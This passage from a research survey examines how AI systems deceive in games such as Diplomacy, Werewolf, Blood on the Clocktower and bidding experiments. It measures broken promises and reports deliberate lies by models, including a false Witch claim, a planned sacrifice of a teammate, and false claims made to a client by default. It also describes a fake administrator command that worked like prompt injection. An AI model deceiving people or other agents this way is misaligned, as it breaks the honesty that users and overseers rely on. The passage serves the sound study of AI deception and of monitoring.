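Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", but acknowledged that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. Mike Lewis, a member of the team, went further, saying that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies.

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) examined game transcripts and called Cicero "an expert liar". In the paper's main example, Cicero was playing France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't just have changed its mind, because it made the plan with Germany before making the promise to England. In another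 game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement, then explained that it had expected Russia to attack first.

The North Sea case looks like deception under the definition used here, whatever Cicero's developers wanted, because Cicero gave England a false belief and stood to gain from it. It is less certain whether Cicero's planner had already chosen the attack when Cicero reassured England. The promise may have concerned a later turn, in which case it would have reflected how people talk in such positions rather than Cicero's own plan. The transcripts show the order of the messages but not the moves Cicero was planning when it sent them. Cicero computed an intent for each message, so a log of those intents could help settle the question.

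Another of Park and colleagues' examples is weaker, because imitation of human players explains it at least as well as strategy does. After a ten-minute outage, Cicero falsely told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend, which may have won some trust. But Brown and colleagues report that the language model tended to invent details about its personal life because human players often chat about theirs. They say they blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce such errors.

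Part of the dispute is about what "deceptive" means. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classifies Cicero as deceptive because of what it led other players to accept, while agreeing that its developers aimed for honesty. But "largely honest" is also a claim about frequency, which a few selected examples can't refute. Testing it requires counting Cicero's broken promises across many games and comparing the result with how often human players break theirs.

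### A count over 24 games

Wongkamjan and colleagues made such a count in 24 games, where two to four people played and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. They collected 27,665 messages. The people knew that a computer was playing, but not which players it controlled. Before each round of talks, they entered the moves they were planning. They also marked every message they sent as true, false or neutral, and every message they received as true or false. The researchers recorded Cicero's intents.

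The researchers trained software to turn English sentences into a formal description of the moves mentioned. They counted a commitment as broken if a player promised a move that was not among its final orders. They counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient made the suggested move and had not originally planned to. For example, England persuaded Germany if Germany had been planning to enter the North Sea but moved to Sweden at England's suggestion.

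| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Successful persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | 7.0% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |

In an average game, each copy of Cicero broke about 1.3 commitments and each person about 1.4. The percentages for broken commitments make Cicero look about twice as reliable as people because they are shares of all messages, including small talk, and Cicero sent far more messages than people did. The counts are also rough. In an accuracy check, only about half of the broken commitments that the software reported were real, and it missed about 29% of the real ones. It could not detect a false promise of a general alliance, because no specific move was involved. *Should I Trust You?* (2025)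 instead uses Cicero's estimates of what positions are worth to identify proposals that are probably deceptive.

The study therefore gives some support to the claim that Cicero was largely honest by the low standards of Diplomacy players. Even if half of the reported broken commitments were errors, Cicero still broke some, so the study does not support the claim that it never betrayed anyone.

People were poor judges of which messages were lies. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people, but senders had marked only five of the 162 suspected human messages as lies. People also lied more to Cicero, in about 5% of their messages to it compared with 2% of those to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that they did so because they expected Cicero not to hold a grudge.

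Cicero won 20 of the 24 games despite being less persuasive than people, so its success probably came more from tactics than from talk. An experiment with 180 games among copies of Cicero supports this. Some copies could exchange ordinary messages, messages reduced to game moves, or random messages from old games, while the rest stayed silent. The best form of communication added only about 0.2 more supply centers than random messages did, and that difference could have been chance. Playing France rather than Russia added 2.8. Cicero's wins are therefore weak evidence of skill at deception, though the experiment doesn't show that talk is useless against people.

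### Language models take the seven seats

Cicero was built for Diplomacy, while AI Diplomacy, which the company Every launched in June 2025, let general language models play without special training. The company listed 18 models and ran dozens of games lasting up to 36 hours each. Duffy and colleagues report more controlled games, in which each model they ranked played France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small. Each turn included three rounds of negotiation, and play stopped no later than the end of 1925 on the game's calendar.

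The harness described the board in text, including each unit's nearest enemies and legal moves. Each model kept a private diary and rated every other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. If a model gave an invalid order or took longer than 30 seconds, the harness retried and, if that failed, ordered the unit to hold.

Even the plain, standard prompt behind this ranking, given in Duffy and colleagues' appendix, set the goal of "world domination" and told the model to "Expand aggressively". After each negotiation, another prompt asked the model which moves it had agreed to and whether it intended to carry them out. That question may have given the model the idea of breaking its promises.

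To measure reliability, Duffy and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o find promises in France's messages and another compare them with France's next orders. They tested four models this way, in eight games each. The models broke between 35.2% and 51.2% of their promises on average. These figures are shares of promises, while Cicero's are shares of all messages, so the two can't be compared. The table gives the share broken for each kind of promise.

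| Model | Non-aggression or protection | Staying out of a conflict | Joint attack | Supporting a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood which promises would put them at a disadvantage if kept, but incompetence could explain much of the same pattern. A model can keep a promise to stay out of a conflict by doing nothing, but to support an ally's attack it must write the right order at the right time. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise. Mistral-Small, which often left its units where they were, had the highest rate of broken promises to attack, as one would expect from a passive player.

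Kimi K2 broke 49.3% of its promises of non-aggression and protection, compared with 18.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These broken promises are harder to excuse, because breaking a non-aggression pact takes an order to attack. But eight games per model is a small sample, and the judge may have made mistakes. Duffy and colleagues tested it on 50 messages and found 84% agreement, but all three judges in the test were GPT-4o with different settings. The test therefore shows that GPT-4o was fairly consistent, but doesn't show whether its judgments were correct.

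### Replaying one moment

Full games are expensive, with the 20-game test costing up to $250 for one model, and their results vary a lot by chance. Duffy and colleagues therefore developed Critical State Analysis, which restarts a game from one important position and replays a single phase 30 to 120 times. They can change one thing, such as the wording of a prompt, and see how the results differ. This takes about one eightieth of the text processing needed to play the same number of full games.

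Repeating the list of legal moves in the prompt, adding worked examples and leaving out the history of earlier orders all helped Devstral-Small write orders that worked.

The researchers also used the method to study persuasion. In a position from spring 1920, every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey to improve these relationships with one tactic, such as reasoning, apologizing or lying, and ran each tactic 20 times. Mistral-Small played the other six powers. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, and appeals to reason, empathy or fairness rarely worked. A fake administrator's command, much like the prompt injection in the MIT contest, succeeded 31% of the time.

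Because the researchers told Turkey when to lie, the experiment measured whether lies worked, not whether a model would choose to tell them. It also counted a success whenever another power stopped calling Turkey an enemy, even though that power might still have attacked Turkey on the next turn. This kind of replay gives good evidence about cause and effect in one position, but it can't show how often such positions come up or how trust builds over a long game.

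### Did o3 win by deceit, and did Claude prefer peace?

Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* reports that in AI Diplomacy, OpenAI's o3 kept up false alliances for dozens of turns before betraying its partners. In one game it led a coalition against Germany while secretly protecting it, then took the victory for itself. Anthropic's Claude models reportedly preferred peace "even when it meant certain defeat". Every streamed these games and chose which moments to highlight.

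The paper's count of broken promises included neither o3 nor any Claude model, so it can't confirm that o3 broke more promises than its rivals or that Claude broke fewer.

Among the twelve models in the appendix, o3 had the highest game score, which combines survival, supply centers and a bonus for winning early. It scored 41.2, Kimi K2 40.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 39.5, but the margins of error were around 3 points, so o3's lead is not reliable. Other powers also stayed on good terms with o3 as its army grew, which could mean that it deceived them successfully or treated them well.

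Duffy and colleagues also had o3 and Kimi K2 play without any conversation. Under this condition, o3's lead grew from 0.65 points, which could easily be chance, to 3.1, which probably was not. The lead should have shrunk if o3 had owed its success mainly to deceit. Duffy and colleagues suggest that alliances had made o3 less likely to take territory from its allies, which is nearly the opposite of the popular account. However, the comparison involves only one rival, and the opponents were much weaker than the models in Every's games.

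The paper describes one apparent betrayal by o3. Playing Russia, it offered Turkey a ceasefire in exchange for Constantinople. Kimi K2, playing Turkey, accepted, and o3 took the city and also moved on Ankara. So o3 could benefit from an agreement it did not honor, but one case isn't enough to conclude that it usually won this way.

The evidence for Claude's peacefulness is weaker. Most models rated other powers as more hostile when they held more supply centers themselves, but Claude Opus 4 did not. That fits Every's description, though friendly ratings don't establish that Claude moved peacefully. The appendix's score table includes no Claude model, so it can't be used to tell whether a preference for peace made Claude lose any games. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may play quite differently.

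### Finding out what a player intended

Diplomacy provides good evidence that language models will break agreements when told to conquer a map, including some agreements they could have kept. Their intentions when they made those agreements are much harder to establish. In one game, Kimi K2 played France, and in fall 1906 it threatened Italy with war unless Italy withdrew its armies. Italy complied, but France invaded anyway in spring 1908. Kimi K2 wrote in its diary that its army in Tuscany could threaten Italy and that moving it to Rome would prepare for further expansion. The diary shows that the attack was deliberate, but not whether Kimi K2 was already planning it in 1906.

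Duffy and colleagues' harness collects some of the evidence needed to tell whether a broken promise was a lie or a mistake. After the talks, it prompts each model to write privately whether it intends to do what it agreed to. Researchers could compare these notes with the earlier messages and later orders. A model that promised support and then wrote privately that it would not give it probably lied, while one that wrote that it would give support and then submitted an invalid order probably made a mistake.

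A model's note might still misstate its reasons for a move, as might the explanations models gave for their signals in the crisis simulations in King's College London's *Shall we play a game*. Researchers could test a note by restarting the game just after it, changing what it says about the promise, and seeing whether the order changes too. If the order stayed the same, the note would be poor evidence of the model's intentions.

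## Werewolf, Clocktower and other games of hidden roles

Lies are easier to identify in Werewolf than in Diplomacy, where researchers often can't tell whether a broken promise began as a lie. Werewolf's rules give some players a secret identity and a reason to hide it. A werewolf who claims to be a villager is lying, and researchers can confirm this from the game record. They still have to measure how well the lie works and how well the other players detect it.

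### What random votes would produce

Werewolf alternates between night and day. Each night the werewolves, who know one another, secretly kill a villager. Each day the survivors talk and then vote to exile someone. The villagers win by exiling every werewolf, and the werewolves win once there are as many werewolves as villagers.

Villagers who vote at random still win some games. Suppose a game has eight players, two of them werewolves, and no special roles. The werewolves kill a villager on the first night, leaving five villagers and two werewolves, and every vote then exiles a random survivor. The easiest way to calculate the villagers' chance of winning is to work backward from the end of the game.

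| Survivors when voting starts | How the villagers can win | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 werewolf, 2 villagers | Exile the werewolf now | 1/3 |
| 1 werewolf, 4 villagers | Exile the werewolf now, or miss and try again with 2 villagers left | 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3 = 7/15 |
| 2 werewolves, 3 villagers | Exile one werewolf now and the other the next day | 2/5 × 1/3 = 2/15 |
| 2 werewolves, 5 villagers | Exile a werewolf and reach the second row, or miss and reach the third | 2/7 × 7/15 + 5/7 × 2/15 = 8/35 |

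Villagers who vote at random win 8 games in 35, or about 23%, and the werewolves win the other 77%. A model that won 75% of these games as a werewolf would have done slightly worse than a werewolf facing random villagers, so its win rate would not show that it lies well. The other rows give baselines for smaller games. Random villagers win 13% of the time with six players, two werewolves and a first-night kill, and 47% with five players, one werewolf and no death before the first vote. Readers therefore need to know which game produced a win rate in order to interpret it.

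The voting rule can matter even more than the number of players. In *Werewolf Arena*, Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen (2024) simulated 100,000 eight-player games without discussion, and the villagers won only 1.2%. The rules exile a player only if more than half of the votes name that player, which rarely happens when votes are random. With two werewolves and three villagers left, all three villagers have to pick the same werewolf, because the werewolves never vote for each other. The chance of that is 1 in 32. If a randomly chosen player had to leave every round, the chance of exiling a werewolf would be 2 in 5.

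Bailis and colleagues also report that the villagers won every simulated game when the Seer announced each werewolf it found and everyone believed it. That seems too high, because in their published pseudocode the werewolves kill the Seer on the first night in about 15% of games, which leaves the villagers almost no chance. Still, the two simulations show that the villagers' chances depend heavily on whether players believe one another.

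### From AIWolf to Kaggle

The AIWolf contest has set Werewolf programs against each other since 2014. *AIWolfDial 2023* (Kano, Watanabe and colleagues, 2023) describes two divisions, one for programs that use a simplified artificial language and one for those that speak ordinary Japanese or English. In 2023 the second division played five-player games with a Seer, a werewolf, two villagers and a "possessed" human who wanted the werewolf to win. Six agents entered in Japanese and three in English, and most relied on ChatGPT.

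Human judges rated the conversations on criteria that did not mention win rates, so the team behind one agent, ChatWolf, decided that fluent talk mattered more than winning. The organizers found the agents much better than the year before, but agents' words sometimes contradicted their actions. Kano and colleagues also doubted that the agents could keep up a lie, which requires tracking the true situation, the false one, and how both look to everyone else.

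*Werewolf Arena* ran six models from Google and OpenAI in a common harness instead of inviting entrants. Its main novelty was bidding for the right to speak. Before each turn, every player bid from 0, meaning it preferred to listen, to 4, meaning someone had addressed it and it had to respond. The highest bidder spoke next. In one game the Seer exposed a werewolf, and both werewolves immediately bid 4 while the rest of the village bid 0 or 2.

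Bailis and colleagues took a trial vote after every message to find out which remarks changed minds, without letting the results affect the game. On average, a majority had formed between the second and fifth messages of a debate, so being able to speak early was valuable.

In a ten-game final between the best model from each company, Gemini 1.5 Pro did better than GPT-4, especially as the villagers. GPT-4's werewolves made the villagers suspicious with their long, formal messages, and spoke about 3.1 times per round, compared with 1.8 for Gemini's. Bailis and colleagues acknowledge that ten games per pair may be too few for reliable results.

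They also examined how often villagers believed a Seer who correctly named a werewolf. GPT-4o's villagers exiled the werewolf 91% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro's 55% and GPT-3.5's 20%. These percentages are consistent with very small samples. GPT-4o's 91%, for example, could be 10 out of 11. Villagers need to be persuasive as much as werewolves do, because a Seer who correctly names a werewolf doesn't help its team if the other villagers don't believe it.

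Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* describes a later contest that built on *Werewolf Arena*. The later contest used six players per game, added an elected mayor to give the villagers something to discuss on the first day, and rated each model separately as a werewolf and as a villager. OpenAI's GPT-5 led overall and as a werewolf. Each pair of models played ten games, so a model in the original group of seven would have played about 30 as a werewolf. By the rule of thumb given earlier, the 95% margin for 30 games is about 124 Elo points, far more than the 34 points between Kimi K2 and Grok 4 as werewolves.

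Foaster also recorded what each model wrote privately before it spoke. In one game, Kimi K2, playing a werewolf, mentioned whom the werewolves had attacked on a night when nobody died. Only the werewolves and the Witch, who has a potion that saves a victim, could have known that. When challenged, Kimi K2 claimed to be the Witch. In its private note, it called the claim "my only play to survive" and predicted that the real Witch would stay silent to avoid exposing herself, which leaves little doubt that the lie was deliberate. The other players hesitated, but the Witch later used her other potion, a poison, to undo the deception.

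Kaggle's Werewolf contest is the largest, and the two Gemini 3 models led it when it opened in February 2026. According to Kelly, these models could spot contradictions between what a player claimed and how it voted, and use them to win over their teammates. However, the leaderboard gives each model a single equilibrium rating, so readers can't tell how much of a model's rank comes from lying and how much from catching liars.

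### Patel's Clocktower games

Blood on the Clocktower is harder than Werewolf because every player has a special role, and some of the information good players get from their powers is false. Patel spent about $20,000 on computing to build a harness and run the games. The ranking comes from 386 games, with each team made up of copies of a single model.

The best player was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It finished about 430 Elo points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. Patel translates the gap into a 92% chance that Astra wins a game between them. Blanco (2026) reports in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* that Astra was 580 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, which implies a win rate of about 97%. These percentages come from the rating formula, and with 386 games spread over many pairings, any two models probably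 played each other only a few times. Still, gaps this large are unlikely to be luck, and they emerged in about half a year.

In the game mentioned earlier, in which the Demon won the village's trust by accusing its own teammate, Astra played evil and Claude Opus 5.5 played good. The Demon, Harper, was posing as the Investigator, a good player who learns who the evil players might be. The teammate, Alex, was the Baron, whose power helps the evil team even after the Baron dies. In a private message, Alex called itself "expendable" and predicted that an Undertaker, a good player who learns the roles of people the village has executed, might see the Baron and strengthen Harper's story. After the village executed Alex, the Undertaker announced that "Harper's ping was real", and the evil team won. The plan depended on what an opponent would learn, how that opponent would interpret it, and what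 the rest of the village would then believe.

The good players made a subtle mistake. The Undertaker had proved that Harper knew who was evil, but the Demon knows that too. Suppose the village first thinks Harper is equally likely to be the Investigator or the Demon. If a real Investigator would always name an evil player, and a Demon would accuse its own teammate with probability *q*, the chance that Harper is the Demon after the Undertaker's report is *q*/(1 + *q*).

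| How often a Demon would sacrifice a teammate | Chance that Harper is the Demon |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% |

The village is right to trust Harper if Demons rarely make this sacrifice, but if they always make it, the Undertaker's report is no evidence of Harper's loyalty. The sacrifice works best when opponents don't expect it, like a bluff in poker. An opponent that had seen Astra do this in earlier games might not have been fooled.

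In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played evil against Opus 4.6. One of the good players was the Saint, and the evil team wins immediately if the Saint is executed. The village had correctly identified the Demon and was about to execute it. An evil player who would become the new Demon if the old one died joined in the accusations, but argued that if the game continued after the execution, the village should execute the Saint next, because the Saint would then be the only thing left unexplained.

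This sounded reasonable because killing the Demon normally ends the game. The Saint, sure that the accused player was the Demon, accepted it as a "fair deal", and the Demon used its last speech to insist that the village keep the bargain. The evil player's private reasoning shows that she understood the advantage. She noted that the village would have no way to know she had taken over.

Both games are good evidence that current models can plan a deception together and adapt it to what other players know. Patel picked them as impressive examples, so they don't show how often models do this. Patel also writes that the games reveal limits in how well the models reason and plan over a long game. Blanco reports that 538 of the games are public, with every player's reasoning, so someone could count how often evil players proposed a sacrifice and how often it worked.

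### Earlier teams that barely cooperated

Not long before, evil teams had played much worse in a series of a few dozen Clocktower games where all the players were copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet or Claude 4 Opus. The Demon learns of three good roles that nobody holds, which are safe to impersonate, and should share them with its teammates, but none of the Demons did. The Spy, an evil player who learns everyone's role, never told the Demon which good players were the most dangerous, although it recorded this in its own notes.

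When the developer added advice to the prompt that evil players should share such information by private message, those players followed only the specific suggestions. The good players also cooperated poorly. In one game, a player invented a rule about when the Investigator's information is reliable, and three others accepted it without checking and voted for an execution based on it. The executed player turned out to be the Demon, so the good team won, and a table of wins would count the game as successful detection.

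Bauer (2025) also studied older models and reached a similar conclusion in *Deception, Persuasion, and Trust*. Openly available language models played Secret Hitler, in which a secret group of fascists tries to take over a government of liberals. As fascists, the models often gave themselves away, and their games were about 40% shorter than games between people. Prompting the models to reason step by step or giving them a memory did not help, and fascist win rates fell by as much as 23.2%. Simple rule-based programs voted the same way as expert human players 86.7% of the time, compared with 59.7% for the language model Llama 3.1 70B.

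Models appear to have learned to conspire in about a year, probably mainly because they became more capable. But Patel's harness also differed from the earlier one, and Patel's examples are highlights, while the earlier observations describe typical games. Running the older Claude models in Patel's harness would separate these explanations.

### An independent Clocktower table

Clocktower Radio, a separate project, publishes results for 25 entries, some of which are the same model at different reasoning settings. Each match consists of two eight-player games. According to the project's *How It Works*, the roles stay the same in the second game but the models swap teams. The table gives separate win rates for good and evil, and this selection shows how much they can differ.

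| Model | Rating | Wins as good | Wins as evil | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1747 ± 105 | 76% | 74% | 34 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1743 ± 101 | 88% | 58% | 26 |
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning | 1678 ± 55 | 78% | 52% | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1636 ± 77 | 68% | 42% | 31 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 1568 ± 46 | 69% | 37% | 87 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1227 ± 92 | 13% | 37% | 30 |
| All 1,322 games | | 60% | 40% | |

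The last row is the baseline. Good teams win 60% of all games, so a model that wins 58% on each side is slightly below average as good and far above average as evil. The margins of error are wide because most models have played fewer than a hundred matches, and the top seven entries are too close to rank.

The table differs from Patel's on one pair of models. Patel's ratings put Astra 430 points above Opus 4.6 and 580 above GPT-5.4, so Opus 4.6 is 150 points above GPT-5.4 and should win about 70% of their games. Clocktower Radio puts GPT-5.4 ahead by 42 points, even at a low reasoning setting. The margin of error on that gap is roughly 95 points, so luck in Clocktower Radio's games would not be enough to explain a difference of about 190 points, though Patel's ratings also have a margin of error. Differences between the harnesses may well explain some of it.

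Clocktower Radio's harness makes the models compress their memories of the game, to imitate human forgetfulness, and consider several possible explanations of the evidence before they act. Performance improved significantly after the developer added the second requirement, even among models that already reason before answering. The good team's success in these games is therefore partly a result of the harness's instructions on how to reason.

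The rules of the contest changed too. According to a log by Clocktower Radio (2026), in March the developer limited private messages to two recipients, let accused players speak first in their own defense, and began voiding games after repeated errors. The first change probably affects how evil teams conspire, and the second how well they escape. If the table combines games from before and after these changes, models that played at different times faced slightly different tests.

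### Is lying the same skill as catching lies?

In Clocktower Radio's full table, models that win more often as good also tend to win more often as evil, with a correlation of about 0.76. Some of this correlation must come from general competence, since a model that forgets who has died or misunderstands its own power will do badly on either team.

Models with the same win rate as evil can have very different win rates as good. DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast each won 37% of their games as evil, close to the average of 40%, but as good, Grok won 69% and DeepSeek 13%. Strong opponents can't explain DeepSeek's low win rate as good, because it faced the same opponents in both roles. Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro have nearly the same rating, though one has the best record as evil in the table and the other has the best record as good.

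Patel's games support the same conclusion. According to Blanco, OpenAI's models led Anthropic's because they did better in the good role, where they were more skeptical of isolated pieces of evidence. The two companies' models did almost equally well as evil. The difference between them was therefore mostly in how well their models resisted lies, even though Patel titled the post "The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win".

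Team games allow only an imprecise comparison of the skills, however, because an evil team also wins by choosing the right people to kill at night, and a good team by coordinating its powers. A very simple game called Carrot-Parsnip removes most of these other factors. Four of its five players are Carrots and one is secretly the Parsnip. After three rounds of conversation, everyone votes, and the Carrots win only if at least three votes fall on the Parsnip. There are no powers or night kills, so the Carrots can rely only on what the others say. If they eliminated someone at random, they would win 20% of games.

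In 250 games among copies of GPT-4o-mini, the Carrots won 63, or 25%. They failed to eliminate anyone in 21 games and chose correctly in 27.5% of the rest, which is slightly better than chance. Five small, inexpensive models then played a round-robin, with each model playing 50 games per role.

| Model | Wins as Carrots (detecting) | Wins as Parsnip (deceiving) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 78% | 64% |
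| Llama 4 Maverick | 32% | 76% |
| Ministral 8B | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 22% | 50% |

The original table has the two column headings the other way round, but this must be a mistake, because the accompanying discussion describes Grok as unusually good at detection and only the arrangement here matches GPT-4o-mini's 25% score as Carrots in the first test. Read this way, Grok was more than twice as good as any other model at finding the Parsnip and about average at being the Parsnip. With 50 games per role, chance can't plausibly explain Grok's lead in detection, but the differences in the second column are mostly within the margin of error.

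A liar's success also depends on who is listening. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 won all ten of its games as the Parsnip against Grok, the best detector in the round-robin, but only five of nine against copies of itself. *Hoodwinked*, an older study of a murder game, found that better talk helped the killer mainly when the other players had no direct evidence. Players who had not witnessed the murder were less likely to vote against the more advanced model in 19 of 24 comparisons between models. With eyewitnesses, the more advanced model did better only 55% of the time.

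The results from several games therefore suggest that telling lies and catching them are overlapping but distinct skills. A model can be much better at catching lies than at telling them, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use one AI system to monitor another. *Beyond Static Truthfulness Benchmarks* proposes a tournament that would measure both skills more cleanly, using the party game Two Truths and One Lie. Models would take turns writing two true statements and a false one for others to judge. A judge guessing at random would be right a third of the time, and players couldn't win by choosing well whom to kill at night, as they can in Werewolf.

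### Teams of copies

Patel's format puts one model on each team, which makes it easy to assign credit for a win but may make models look better at conspiring than they are. Two copies of a model are likely to prefer the same plan, so each can predict the other without much discussion. Agents from different developers might have trouble agreeing on a sacrifice like Alex's.

Being copies of the same model is not enough for good teamwork, as the earlier Claude games showed, and it can even hurt. In one of Foaster's games, two werewolves played by Grok 4 gave themselves away by always defending each other at once. A villager observed, "That's not just alignment — it's synchronization." The village exiled one werewolf, and the Witch poisoned the other the next night.

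The more serious problem is that the format may reveal who is on which team. If every good player is a copy of one model and every evil player a copy of another, a good player can look for whoever writes differently, without detecting any lies. Bailis and colleagues thought this happened in *Werewolf Arena*, where both finalists seemed able to recognize the other team by its style. It could also have helped OpenAI's models in Patel's games, where their apparent skepticism about evidence might partly have been recognition of Claude's writing style.

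A control experiment with Carrot-Parsnip suggests that a player's style only partly explains why others eliminate it. Four copies of Grok played with one copy of Claude Haiku 3, and half of the games had no Parsnip. The players knew that this was possible, but not which games it applied to. They eliminated Haiku in 23 of 50 games when it was the Parsnip and in 5 of 50 when there was no Parsnip. They never eliminated a Grok in the games without a Parsnip. The much higher rate when Haiku was the Parsnip means that Grok was also reacting to something Haiku did in that role.

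A tournament could avoid the problem by mixing models within each team. The post *hidden role games as a trusted model eval* describes a version for One Night Ultimate Werewolf in which players use pseudonyms and the researcher swaps in one model at a time. If a team does better after a single swap, researchers can attribute the improvement to the new model. This design would also show whether models can conspire with different models, which seems closer to what would happen if agents from several companies met outside a game.

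### Borrowed tactics and compulsory lies

Language models were probably trained on a great deal of writing about these games, since people have played Werewolf and its relative Mafia for decades and have written guides to both. Human players call turning on a teammate to gain trust "bussing". The tactic had also appeared in AI games before Patel's. The Decoder reported on a Werewolf test in which a werewolf sacrificed its partner to look more trustworthy, and one version of Kimi K2 regularly did the same in Foaster's games. Astra may have been applying a known tactic rather than inventing one, although it still had to identify the Baron as the right teammate to sacrifice.

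The earlier Claude games suggest that associations from training can affect play. Dead players in Clocktower may keep talking, but the Claude models repeatedly questioned whether the dead could send messages. They stopped when the prompt called dead players "ghosts". Evil players also kept treating the Investigator as a continuing threat, though that role learns something only at the start. They did not make the same mistake about the Chef or the Librarian, which have the same limit. Playing a familiar game with new names and altered rules would help separate reasoning from recall.

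An evil player's lies reveal little about a model's propensity to deceive, because the role requires them. Good players' lies could be more informative, because good players are free to be honest but sometimes benefit from lying. In One Night Ultimate Werewolf, where roles can change hands during the night, a villager may falsely claim to have swapped two players' roles, hoping that a werewolf will think it has changed sides and confess. Clocktower Radio counts 210 occasions on which a player pretended to use the Slayer's power to shoot a suspect, but it does not separate good players from evil ones, so the count does not show how often models chose to lie when their role did not require it.

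## Controlled experiments that test what tournaments suggest

In the game Werewolf, a player in the werewolf role has to lie, so its lies don't show whether a model would choose to lie. To test that, researchers can design a game in which honesty is a reasonable option and decide in advance what counts as deception. They can also change one thing at a time, whereas in a tournament the opponents, the roles and the course of play all vary together. If a model lies less when only the game's story changes, the new story caused the drop.

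### Choosing whether to deceive

In *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026), five players secretly choose their own roles. Cooperators try to complete a mission, and defectors sabotage it while posing as cooperators. Each player secretly plays a card, and the group sees all five cards without knowing who played which. The players discuss the result and vote on whether to continue or accuse someone. Even if all five cooperated perfectly, they would have about a 9% chance of producing enough bad cards to look like sabotage, so a defector can plausibly blame luck.

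The same rules apply in ten settings, including a fantasy quest, and most of the others are realistic. In the insurance setting, for example, cooperators approve claims fairly, while defectors deny them for profit. Twelve models played more than 1,000 games, with at least 30 per model in each setting. The table shows how often some of the models chose to cooperate. The last row averages the published rates for all twelve.

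| Model | Fantasy | Finance | Insurance | Policing | All ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 90% | 99% | 86% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12% | 83% | 95% | 87% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 15% | 100% | 12% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 13% | 23% | 22% | 20% |
| All twelve models | 60% | 54% | 86% | 75% | 72% |

Someone who tested the models only in the fantasy game would have concluded that Qwen2.5 nearly always chooses to deceive and that Gemma 3 27B is trustworthy. But Gemma defected in 88% of its choices in the policing game. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much the same in every game.

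Gemini's choices may partly be a response to the scoring, because Olson and colleagues set the rewards so that defecting would earn more points on average, to compensate for its risk. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first in the overall ratings while almost always cooperating, so a model could do well without deceiving anyone.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave models a more ordinary reason to lie. Two bidders compete for a client's contract, and each has a private profile listing its real costs and abilities. In one of the 50 scenarios, the client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder can do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500, so neither can truthfully promise everything the client wants. GPT-4o plays the client, who sees only what the bidders write. GPT-4o also checks each claim against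 the profiles, and its judgments agreed closely with those of two human experts on a sample of 50 sessions.

Six models bid under two sets of instructions. The default set told them to highlight their strengths and persuade the client, and the alternative also allowed them to misrepresent themselves if this helped them win. These are the ranges across the six models when each bidder sent a single proposal.

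| | Default instructions | Permission to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals with at least one false claim | 84–94% | 90–98% |
| False claims per proposal | 3.0–3.6 | 3.2–3.9 |
| Contracts won | 2–10% | 0–12% |

The models therefore deceived the client by default, and permission slightly increased the deception. Ying and colleagues also conclude that permission did not help the models win, but the experiment could hardly have detected a benefit. The win rates are so low that the client must usually have chosen neither bidder. In a second version, the bidders debated each other and one always won. Both apparently had the same permission, so any advantage to one bidder was a loss to the other. Giving permission to only one bidder would be a fairer test.

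The paper's larger claim, that deception wins when agents learn from experience, is also doubtful. After several rounds, each model reviewed its results and rewrote its strategy. Win rates rose sharply, with Qwen's going from 8% to 44% under the default instructions, and lying increased. But Gemini won every contract after being advised to compete honestly. The group given this advice was also not very honest, since Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for models given no advice.

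In the four-room game described earlier, Casey and colleagues found that the more capable models in the Claude 5 and GPT-5.6 families were no less deceptive than the weaker ones. When the players learned that one of them knew which room was bad, deception fell in six of the eight models but stayed high in Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. The other players were often skeptical of truthful warnings, which made honesty less effective and therefore less attractive than the rules alone suggest.

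### Announcing one action and taking another

In Diplomacy, a broken promise may be a lie or a later change of mind. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) largely avoids this problem. In its simulated nuclear crisis, each model played a national leader and chose a public signal and a private action at the same time each turn, from a ladder of 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Because the model chose both at once, a later change of mind could not explain a difference between them.

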